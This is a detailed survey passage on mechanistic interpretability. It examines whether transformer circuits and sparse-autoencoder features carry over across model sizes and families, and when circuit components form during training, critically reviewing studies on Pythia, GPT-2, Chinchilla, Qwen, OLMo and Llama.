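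This is the best evidence that the IOI explanation carries over between model sizes, and Sun and Toneva's high congruity scores within the Pythia family agree with it. Still, a ratio of 50% means that unclassified heads account for half the effect. The three ratios also differ in how much they establish, because the tests for classifying heads varied in strictness. A head counted as an S-inhibition head only if ablating its signal about position lowered the logit difference, drew the name movers' attention away from the right name and increased their attention to the wrong one. To count towards the third ratio, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and an attention pattern that looked right on manual inspection.

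IOI was also the only task analyzed in this way. The pronoun and agreement circuits consist mostly of MLPs, and researchers know too little about what those MLPs do to tell whether two models use them in the same way.

### Where the sizes differ

Pythia-160M can perform indirect object identification (IOI) even though its circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Induction heads supply the same signal by a longer path, so duplicate-token heads are not essential for the task.

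In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads lower the right answer's score on IOI, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia. They explain that both names already have high scores when these heads act, and that in Pythia the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. However, Gupta and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M. The two studies may have applied the same label to different heads. Either way, knowing that a Pythia head suppresses copying isn't enough to predict whether removing it will help or harm performance.

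Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it more slowly, on a curve closer to the 160-million-parameter model's. Accuracy on four sets of harder questions, recorded when EleutherAI trained Pythia, showed a similar limit on the speed of learning. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads can form only so fast, which limits how fast the ability can develop. They couldn't check this in the two largest models because finding circuits in them would have taken too much computing. The slower learning could also be due to the lower learning rates EleutherAI used for larger Pythia models.

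Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as more heads sharing the same role. That may be right, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads and the 160-million-parameter one has 144, so its circuits could also be larger because there are more heads to include. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little. If more heads do share each role in larger models, predictions for those models should be about whole classes of heads, since removing any single name mover will matter less.

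Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their study's main limit is that it covers one model family on tasks easy enough for small models. They think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, would show different trends.

### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

Evidence from a second model family, GPT-2, covers only one step up in size. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They found every kind of head from the original circuit in the larger model.

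Negative name movers behave differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small, they attend to all the names and lower the logit of the correct one. GPT-2 medium has one active head of this kind, which attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. This head contributes more to the logit difference than any other. Someone who assumed it worked as it does in GPT-2 small would expect removing it to help the model, but the model relies on it.

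Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to make a prediction about a different task. In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the color of one of them. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colors but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its circuit for this task shared 25 of 32 important heads with its IOI circuit, including the heads that copy the answer. The three inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colors and gave the copying heads no useful signal.

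If the IOI account is right, the copying heads should do better once the inhibition heads attend to the wrong options. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. When they changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy reached 81.5%.

The rise in accuracy is the weaker evidence, because the researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. The effect on the copying heads is better evidence. Without any direct intervention, they attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. An explanation worked out on a small model thus correctly predicted how parts of a larger one would interact, on a task that the small model does badly.

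### An ability that the smaller models lack

Researchers can't compare circuits across model sizes when only the large model can do the task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The model had to answer multiple-choice exam questions with the letter of the right option. It chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the level of guessing.

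The 7-billion-parameter model reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with artificial questions that ask only which option matches a given piece of text. On these, the two smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D. The researchers suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, and that the task is not inherently hard for a network to learn.

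The standard techniques worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component contributed directly to the correct letter and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive total. When they patched the outputs of these components from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer. Content-gatherer heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output.

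Explaining what the correct-letter heads respond to was harder. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss when the options were labelled A, B, C and D. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, in which case they should work for any labels. Changing the separators between the options made no real difference, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the model did badly even without intervention, and the heads seemed not to contribute.

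Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis methods scale, but left open whether other models solve the task in the same way. The smaller models spread evenly over the four letters, as we would expect if they recognized a multiple-choice question but had no correct-letter heads. But Lieberum and colleagues did not look inside those models, and a model that had no information about the correct answer would produce the same pattern. One hint of continuity across sizes comes from Merullo and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 medium, a model about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla. They found heads with a similar role to Chinchilla's content gatherers and gave them the same name.

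### Is the difference due to size or to the design of attention?

Larger models are often newer and have a different architecture. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of attention affects circuits more than the number of parameters does. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, whereas Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Most newer large models use something similar to save memory.

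Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many ablations it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance. The test used two sets of facts, posed as short completions such as the capital of France. One set contained the facts that the model being tested knew, and the other contained only those that every model in the family knew.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
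|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Every Qwen model has lower counts than any Pythia model, though Pythia-6.9B comes fairly close on facts it recalls correctly. Venkatesh concludes that grouped attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, which would make large modern models easier to study than researchers have assumed.

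However, one ablation can disable more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Disabling one set of shared values in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that uses it, which is six of the 12 in a layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven of the 28 in a layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. One ablation in Qwen can therefore equal six or seven in Pythia, more than the two to five that the Pythia models needed on IOI. On induction, six ablations in Qwen could have disabled up to 36 or 42 query heads, more than the 22 and 28 that the larger Pythia models needed. The gap on factual recall is too wide for this difference to explain fully.

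The heads that mattered most in the two larger Qwen models are in layer 0, the first layer, and the same group ranked highest for both IOI and factual recall. If every task needs these heads, perhaps because they do some basic processing of the input, they would rank highest for both tasks without belonging to a circuit for either. Venkatesh disabled a random head in the middle of the model as a control, but ruling out this explanation would require testing whether disabling the top heads also harms performance on unrelated tasks. The same explanation would account for why the top heads in Qwen were the same for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit.

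Venkatesh describes a sudden change between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion Qwen models, above which factual recall depends on a single point. But the text gives the number of ablations for the 0.5-billion model as both one and eight, and the table gives one. If one is right, the counts show no change, and the only remaining evidence is that the most important heads move from layer 4 to layer 0. In the IOI test, the Pythia models gave the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. Pythia-1.4B's average lead was 0.41 logits, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so 80% damage meant a loss of only a third of a logit.

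Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as in attention. Isolating the effect of grouped attention would require training the same model with and without it. The study gives good reason to treat attention design as a possible confound whenever the larger model in a comparison is also newer, but it doesn't establish that design matters more than size.

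### The same task in other families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, keeps size roughly constant and varies the model family, comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. It has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. For IOI, Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The table gives the change in percentage points.

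| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different kind of head matters most in each model, and Xu concludes that researchers should work out the circuit separately for each one. The most important heads also varied between models on three other tasks: greater-than, continuing a series, and recalling which person lives in which city.

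This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers in every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters. Self-repair could explain much of the conflict. When Gupta and colleagues removed the heads that retrieve the right name from Pythia 1B, the rest of the model fully compensated. Tigges and colleagues measured the heads' direct effect, which later repair doesn't hide, while Xu measured accuracy, which includes any compensation. Xu's own results also fit this explanation. Removing the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together cut Pythia's accuracy by 53 points and reversed its preference between the two names, so the name movers can hardly be irrelevant.

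The choice of measure also matters for OLMoE. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of sentences, but in about two-fifths of them it ranked some other word, such as "the", first. A gain of 26 points may therefore mean only that the model became more likely to predict a name. Removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged, but these heads matter a great deal by the measure that Tigges and colleagues used, the logit difference, which fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

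The result for previous-token heads is harder to dismiss. Removing them ruined Pythia's performance on IOI but did not harm OLMo's. The damage was not general, because the same ablation did not lower Pythia's score on greater-than and lowered it by only 6 points on the city task. In the GPT-2 circuit, previous-token heads matter because they feed induction heads, but removing Pythia's induction heads lowered its IOI score by only one point. Pythia may therefore use previous-token heads in some way that the GPT-2 explanation leaves out.

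Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads. On three of the four tasks in OLMoE, removing these heads did more damage than removing the heads chosen for the task: 58 points against 2 on series, 38 against 9 on cities, and a negligible 6 against 5 on greater-than. Xu calls the idea a starting hypothesis to test on other such models. Caution is also warranted because each of the three models comes from a single training run. In addition, GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of Xu's sentences, against 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' very similar ones, a discrepancy Xu doesn't explain.

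Xu's experiments provide a useful comparison for Venkatesh's layer-0 result. When Xu removed five random heads from the first layer of OLMo, accuracy on continuing a series fell by 58 points on average. First-layer heads can therefore be essential to a task even if they have no specific role in it.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

If mechanisms carry over, a circuit found in a small model should help locate the one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Their method has three steps:

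1. They score every head and MLP block in the small model for its importance to a task, which gives a list of scores s.
2. They multiply s by a matrix W to get predicted scores for the components of the large model, and convert each prediction into a number m between 0 and 1.
3. They run the large model on an altered input and set each component's activation to m × (its activation on the original input) + (1 − m) × (its activation on the altered input).

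They train W to keep the large model's output close to normal while making m small for most components, which does not require a known circuit in the large model. They judge a prediction by keeping the top-scoring components, measuring faithfulness, and averaging over circuits of many sizes. The table shows their results for multiple-choice questions with their best training set-up. Unlike the reported ratio, the last column corrects for the score of an untrained, random W.

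| Small and large model | Random W | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
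| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The one full success, in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, came largely because the direct search used for comparison did poorly in that model. Circuits predicted from the 1-billion model scored about the same in the 3- and 8-billion models (0.48 and 0.51), but direct search did well in the 8-billion one. In Qwen2.5, the predictions were barely better than random.

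The small Llama's importance scores do supply some information. When Shao and colleagues shuffled them before applying W, the multiple-choice result in the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.48 to 0.27. On IOI, all the results for that pair were low: 0.25 for a random matrix, 0.28 for the direct search and 0.35 for the best prediction. They therefore help little in deciding whether the two models share the IOI mechanism. A learned matrix can also match components that merely tend to matter for the same tasks, so even a good prediction would not show that the components do the same thing.

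### How large are the largest tested models?

Shao and colleagues note that most circuit discovery uses models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tigges and colleagues checked the IOI steps in detail in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues ablated the name-retrieving heads in models of up to 12 billion.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison at a larger scale, between Llama models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The two models' circuits share 82% of their combined connections on modular arithmetic, 74% on factual questions and 67% on a test of pronoun resolution. The paper matches features between the models by how strongly their activations correlate. Olah and colleagues warned that different features can also correlate, so the overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

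*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. Most smaller models could not do the task consistently, so the mechanistic work focused on models that scored above 80%, including Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters also passed that threshold, so researchers could look for the same mechanism in a much smaller model, though one from a different family.

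The developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't calculate the size ratio between those models and the ones studied. The 405-billion-parameter Llama, from 2024, and Chinchilla, from 2022, are both more than two years older than the leading models. The gap is wider for studies that compare a mechanism between model sizes, because the Pythia models they use date from 2023 and were small even then.

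## Do the parts appear in training when the ability does?

If a mechanism produces an ability, the ability shouldn't appear before the mechanism does, and the two should grow together. Researchers can check this on saved checkpoints of a model they have already explained. If the ability appears before the mechanism, that is evidence against the explanation, at least as an account of the earlier checkpoint. One part of the mechanism can appear before the ability without counting against the explanation, because the mechanism may need other parts that haven't formed yet.

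A part forming at the same time as an ability is weak evidence that it explains the ability, because so much changes at once early in training. In Pythia, previous-token heads, induction heads and name movers all form between about step 500 and step 4,000 of 143,000. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learn subject-verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000. Name movers therefore form at the right time to explain agreement, even though copying names can't determine whether a model should write "is" or "are".

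Changes later in training can coincide too. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) followed one training run of OLMo-2 through 45 checkpoints and counted its retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in a long text. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. As it rose, the average size of the heads' query weights fell, with a correlation of −0.75. The paper doesn't say which change caused the other, because a single run isn't enough to tell.

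Comparing more training runs doesn't necessarily show which part causes an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The order in which the runs formed a previous-token head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy repeated text, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head typically formed 975 steps before the ability appeared. But a training-loss threshold chosen with hindsight ranked the runs equally well, so the correlation alone doesn't single out the head as the cause. The head is still much more useful for forecasting, because the loss crossed the threshold only about 50 steps before the ability appeared.

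### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case of an explanation that fits earlier checkpoints. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This sudden generalization long after memorization is called grokking.

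Nanda and colleagues began with the finished network, which they explained by the clock algorithm. Of 56 possible frequencies, it used five. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. They then defined two measures that they could calculate at any checkpoint:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when the researcher keeps only the parts of the logits that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls once those parts can give the right answer by themselves.
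- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the researcher deletes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five does them little harm. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism instead.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
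| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network was already getting more and more of its training answers from the five frequencies. Test loss dropped only in the cleanup phase, when the network lost its memorized answers, which had presumably been interfering with its answers on new pairs.

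Weight decay seems to drive both circuit formation and cleanup. The sum of the squared weights fell during both phases, faster during cleanup, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

Later work cast doubt on the clock algorithm, as the comparison of seeds showed, but the timing result doesn't depend on the network using that algorithm. Both measures are computed only from the logits, and the rival pizza formula contains the same term, cos(w(a + b − c)), so they would probably rise and fall in much the same way for a network that used the pizza algorithm. We can tell from them when the network began to rely on those frequencies, but not how it combined the two numbers.

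The measures also work only in hindsight because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The model in a new run may learn different frequencies, so nobody can calculate its restricted loss until it has finished or nearly finished learning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the sudden improvement would come.

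### Suppressing syntactic attention

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by how accurately the attention patterns identify the word that each word grammatically depends on.

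In three ordinary training runs, the structure appeared abruptly, and grammatical ability improved sharply soon afterwards. BLiMP measures this ability with pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and the model should give that one the higher probability. The timing is consistent with the ability depending on the structure. But across a set of seeds, models with more of the structure were not better at the task, which gives some reason to doubt that the structure matters.

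Chen and colleagues then added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

Training penalizes the structure when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks, and each model was trained further on them before being tested.

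| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed the sharp improvement in grammar and lowered the final score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That seems a little strong, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' lead over chance on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.50. Chen and colleagues say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The suppressed models were also worse at filling in words and on GLUE, so the damage went beyond grammar. Penalizing attention between the same number of unrelated words would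 help show how much of the harm comes from losing syntax in particular.

Promoting the structure did not improve the model's grammar, and it made the model much worse at its main task. Grammatical ability therefore doesn't keep improving as the structure grows. During training, the promoted models' grammar improved before the structure had finished growing, so a certain amount of it may be enough.

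The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it ended. Suppression for 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models suppressed for much longer never showed the usual sudden rise in the structure, even after the penalty ended. Around step 6,000, the suppressed models' loss dropped, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Models released from the penalty during that drop ended up worst on every measure. The researchers take this as a sign of a critical period, in which the model settles on one strategy and largely loses the chance to develop the other.

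Observing a training run can't distinguish a part that produces an ability from a by-product that happens to appear just before the ability does. Ablating the part in the finished model doesn't fully solve this, because later parts may have adapted to a component that no longer does anything useful, and removing it could still disrupt them. A model that never had the part could adapt to its absence throughout training, so if it still lacks the ability, that is stronger evidence for the explanation than an ablation result.

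The opposite result would have been harder to interpret. If the suppressed models had learned grammar well, that would have shown that BERT can learn it without syntactic attention, but ordinary BERT might still rely on that attention. Intervening in training tests whether a model needs a part to acquire an ability, while ablation tests whether a particular trained model uses that part.

### Supplying a part early

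Training interventions can also add a part before it would normally form. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes. The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level an ideal model would reach with no knowledge of individuals. It started to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau.

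During the plateau, the model increasingly attended to the person's name when it had to give an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model needed this attention to learn the facts. Until it attends to the name, the training signal from a wrong answer doesn't reach the part of the network that should store the fact.

To test this, they trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those from a chosen checkpoint of a reference model. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from step 500 or 1,000, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model. At those steps, the reference model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, and much less to the name. The benefit therefore depended on where the heads attended, not only on whether the patterns came from a trained model. Because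 the experiment replaced all the attention patterns together, it can't show that the name-reading heads alone made the difference.

### Parts that appear first and do nothing

In the biographies, one part forms well before the ability does, and some parts form even when the model never gains the ability. Howe found a previous-token head in OLMo-2 after 1 billion tokens, when the model was no better on repeated text than on new text. The next checkpoint Howe used, at 21 billion tokens, had both the head and the ability.

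Howe then designed an artificial language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition, and trained ten models that had no way to learn copying. All ten still formed the previous-token head. When ten models were trained on a simpler language without repetition, where the head had no other use, none formed it. The head apparently forms when it is useful, even if it is not used for the ability the researcher is studying.

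Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used ablation to test when previous-token heads start to matter. At step 512 of Pythia 1B, these heads already had a sharp attention pattern, but disabling them did no more damage than disabling random heads. Induction heads, which use the output of previous-token heads, had not yet formed, which may explain the result.

Xu also found the reverse order in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, where the heads that come to attend to the first token of the text were already important about 2 billion training tokens before they attended there. Many checkpoint studies date a part by its attention pattern, so they can date it too early or too late. Xu used zero ablation, though, so the evidence that heads can matter before their pattern appears is less secure than the evidence that the pattern can appear before they matter.

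### When the ability comes before the final parts

Subject-verb agreement in Pythia seems at first to fail the timing test. Yao and colleagues counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both, such as "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B scored 99.0%, and the median of ten Pythia-410M runs was 96.9%. Both figures were slightly lower at the end of training.

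The parts kept changing long after that. At first, two heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it stayed so. None of the models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The main head in the finished Pythia 1B does very little at step 2,000. An explanation based on that head is therefore wrong for the earlier checkpoint, but it can still be right for the finished model. A more abstract description fits both stages, as it does across different seeds: neurons at the subject represent its grammatical number, and a few late heads carry that information forward.

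Many of the neurons stayed the same while the heads changed. Of the 21 neurons that accounted for half the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Neurons that had acted through the old head gradually began to act through the new one. Yao and colleagues also report that circuits generally shrink during training, but not steadily. The corresponding set in Pythia 1B had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and still had 41 at step 50,000. At the end of training, replacing the activations of a hand-selected circuit of 18 neurons and one head with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb.

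The set of induction heads changes during training in a similar way. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the heads that qualified as induction heads when the circuit first formed with those that qualified at the end of training, in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Of all the heads that qualified at either point, only about a third qualified at both, because some early heads changed function and other heads became induction heads later.

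A part's effect can even reverse during training. In IOI, Dahiya and Blondin replaced Pythia-160M's activations at the second mention of the repeated name. At step 2,000, when the model still preferred the wrong name, this moved the logit difference by 0.95 towards the right name. At the end of training, the same replacement moved it by 4.12 towards the wrong one. Random vectors had almost the same effects as activations from another sentence, so the result comes from losing the original information. That information hurt the model's performance until the suppressing head could use it. By step 3,000, as accuracy recovered, that head was giving 85% of its attention to the second mention.

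*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo-2 models on a task that gives them labelled examples. From the first checkpoint tested, the models could copy a label that occurred twice. The 1-billion-parameter model did not learn to hold back labels that occurred only once until much later, between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, while the 7-billion model could mostly do this by 42 billion. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so its results give no evidence about the order.

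### Factual recall in OLMo

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model learns real facts during training. It follows OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints up to 838 billion tokens and compares these with the finished model at 2.7 trillion. The questions cover ten relations, seven with mostly places as answers (such as a country's capital) and three with people (such as a film's director). Accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for the place relations and at 293 billion for the people relations. The right person was usually among the model's top ten candidates well before ranking first, so much of the later learning consisted of ranking the candidates.

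Hakimi and colleagues traced which components contributed to each token and sorted them by how widely they were used. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. General heads, which contribute across whole sentences, were the majority at the start. Heads that contribute only to the answer for a particular fact rose from 11 to 99, but the set of these heads kept changing. At 838 billion tokens, it overlapped with the final set by only 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two checkpoints are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the heads were still changing rapidly at the end. The MLPs seemed more stable, though Hakimi and colleagues treated each one as a single unit, which would hide changes among its neurons.

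The number of specialized heads kept increasing long after the model could answer most of the questions. These heads may make recall more reliable or help with rarer facts, but they can't all be necessary for the first correct answers. The tracing method can't show which ones are necessary, because it estimates how much a component contributes without removing it. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) found a more orderly sequence when models learned new facts in further training. There were almost no heads that move information to the final position at first. They emerged while the circuit formed, and the proportions of the different types of heads then stabilized.

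### Changes hidden by a smooth average

Researchers usually look for new mechanisms where the loss drops suddenly, but a model's average loss can fall smoothly while many abilities appear abruptly. If a thousand abilities each arrive in a sudden step at a different time, the steps blur together in the average. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate them. It splits the change in loss in two ways, by example and by the direction in which the weights moved. For one example and one direction,

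change in loss ≈ (slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance the weights moved in it)

with a correction for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. The method then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they need the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered each digit's position but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, while POLCA's best group reached 97%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because POLCA makes separate groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce one very pure group. Better evidence for POLCA is that 36% of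 its groups showed a sudden change after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary-loss groups did.

They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two grammatical categories. Some groups improved suddenly along a direction even though their ordinary loss was smooth.

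POLCA finds candidate moments and the examples they affect, but researchers would still have to look inside the model to see which part formed. The method would also be hard to apply to the public checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, whereas Pythia has a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps for most of training. Two changes 500 steps apart would fall between the same pair of checkpoints about half the time, and would then seem to happen at once.

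## Do weaker models contain the same features?

Circuits consist of heads and MLPs, and features are the information that those parts read and write. A weaker model may therefore fail at a task because it lacks a feature, even if it has the right kinds of heads. To test this, researchers have to find the features in both models and decide which ones correspond. Their usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, gives partly different features each time it is trained.

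### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A model probably represents far more features than it has neurons in a layer, but uses only a few of them on any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these features from the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from that list:

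z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries to zero, and the two b terms are constants. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations, and the matching entry of z gives the strength of that feature on the current token. Together, these directions are called a dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on 768-number activation vectors from GPT-2 small, with at most 64 features active at once.

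Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. One common design adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries in z. Another, TopK, instead keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name each one after training by reading the text on which it is most active.

### Matching features between models

Researchers have three main ways to decide whether two dictionaries contain the same features.

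| Method | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated activation | When two features are active on the same text | Different features that usually occur together look the same, and rare features need a great deal of text |
| Decoder similarity | The directions of two features in one model's activations | It doesn't work between separately trained models, whose axes have no common meaning |
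| Feature-space similarity | The overall geometry of two sets of features | It can be high when a particular feature has no counterpart |

Most studies of decoder similarity count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, so a match is very unlikely to be an accident. But the standard is still loose, because at 0.7 each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

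Studies also differ in what else they require for a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) lets several features match the same counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, which includes a pair only if the encoder and decoder both give that one-to-one pairing and both similarities exceed 0.7. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

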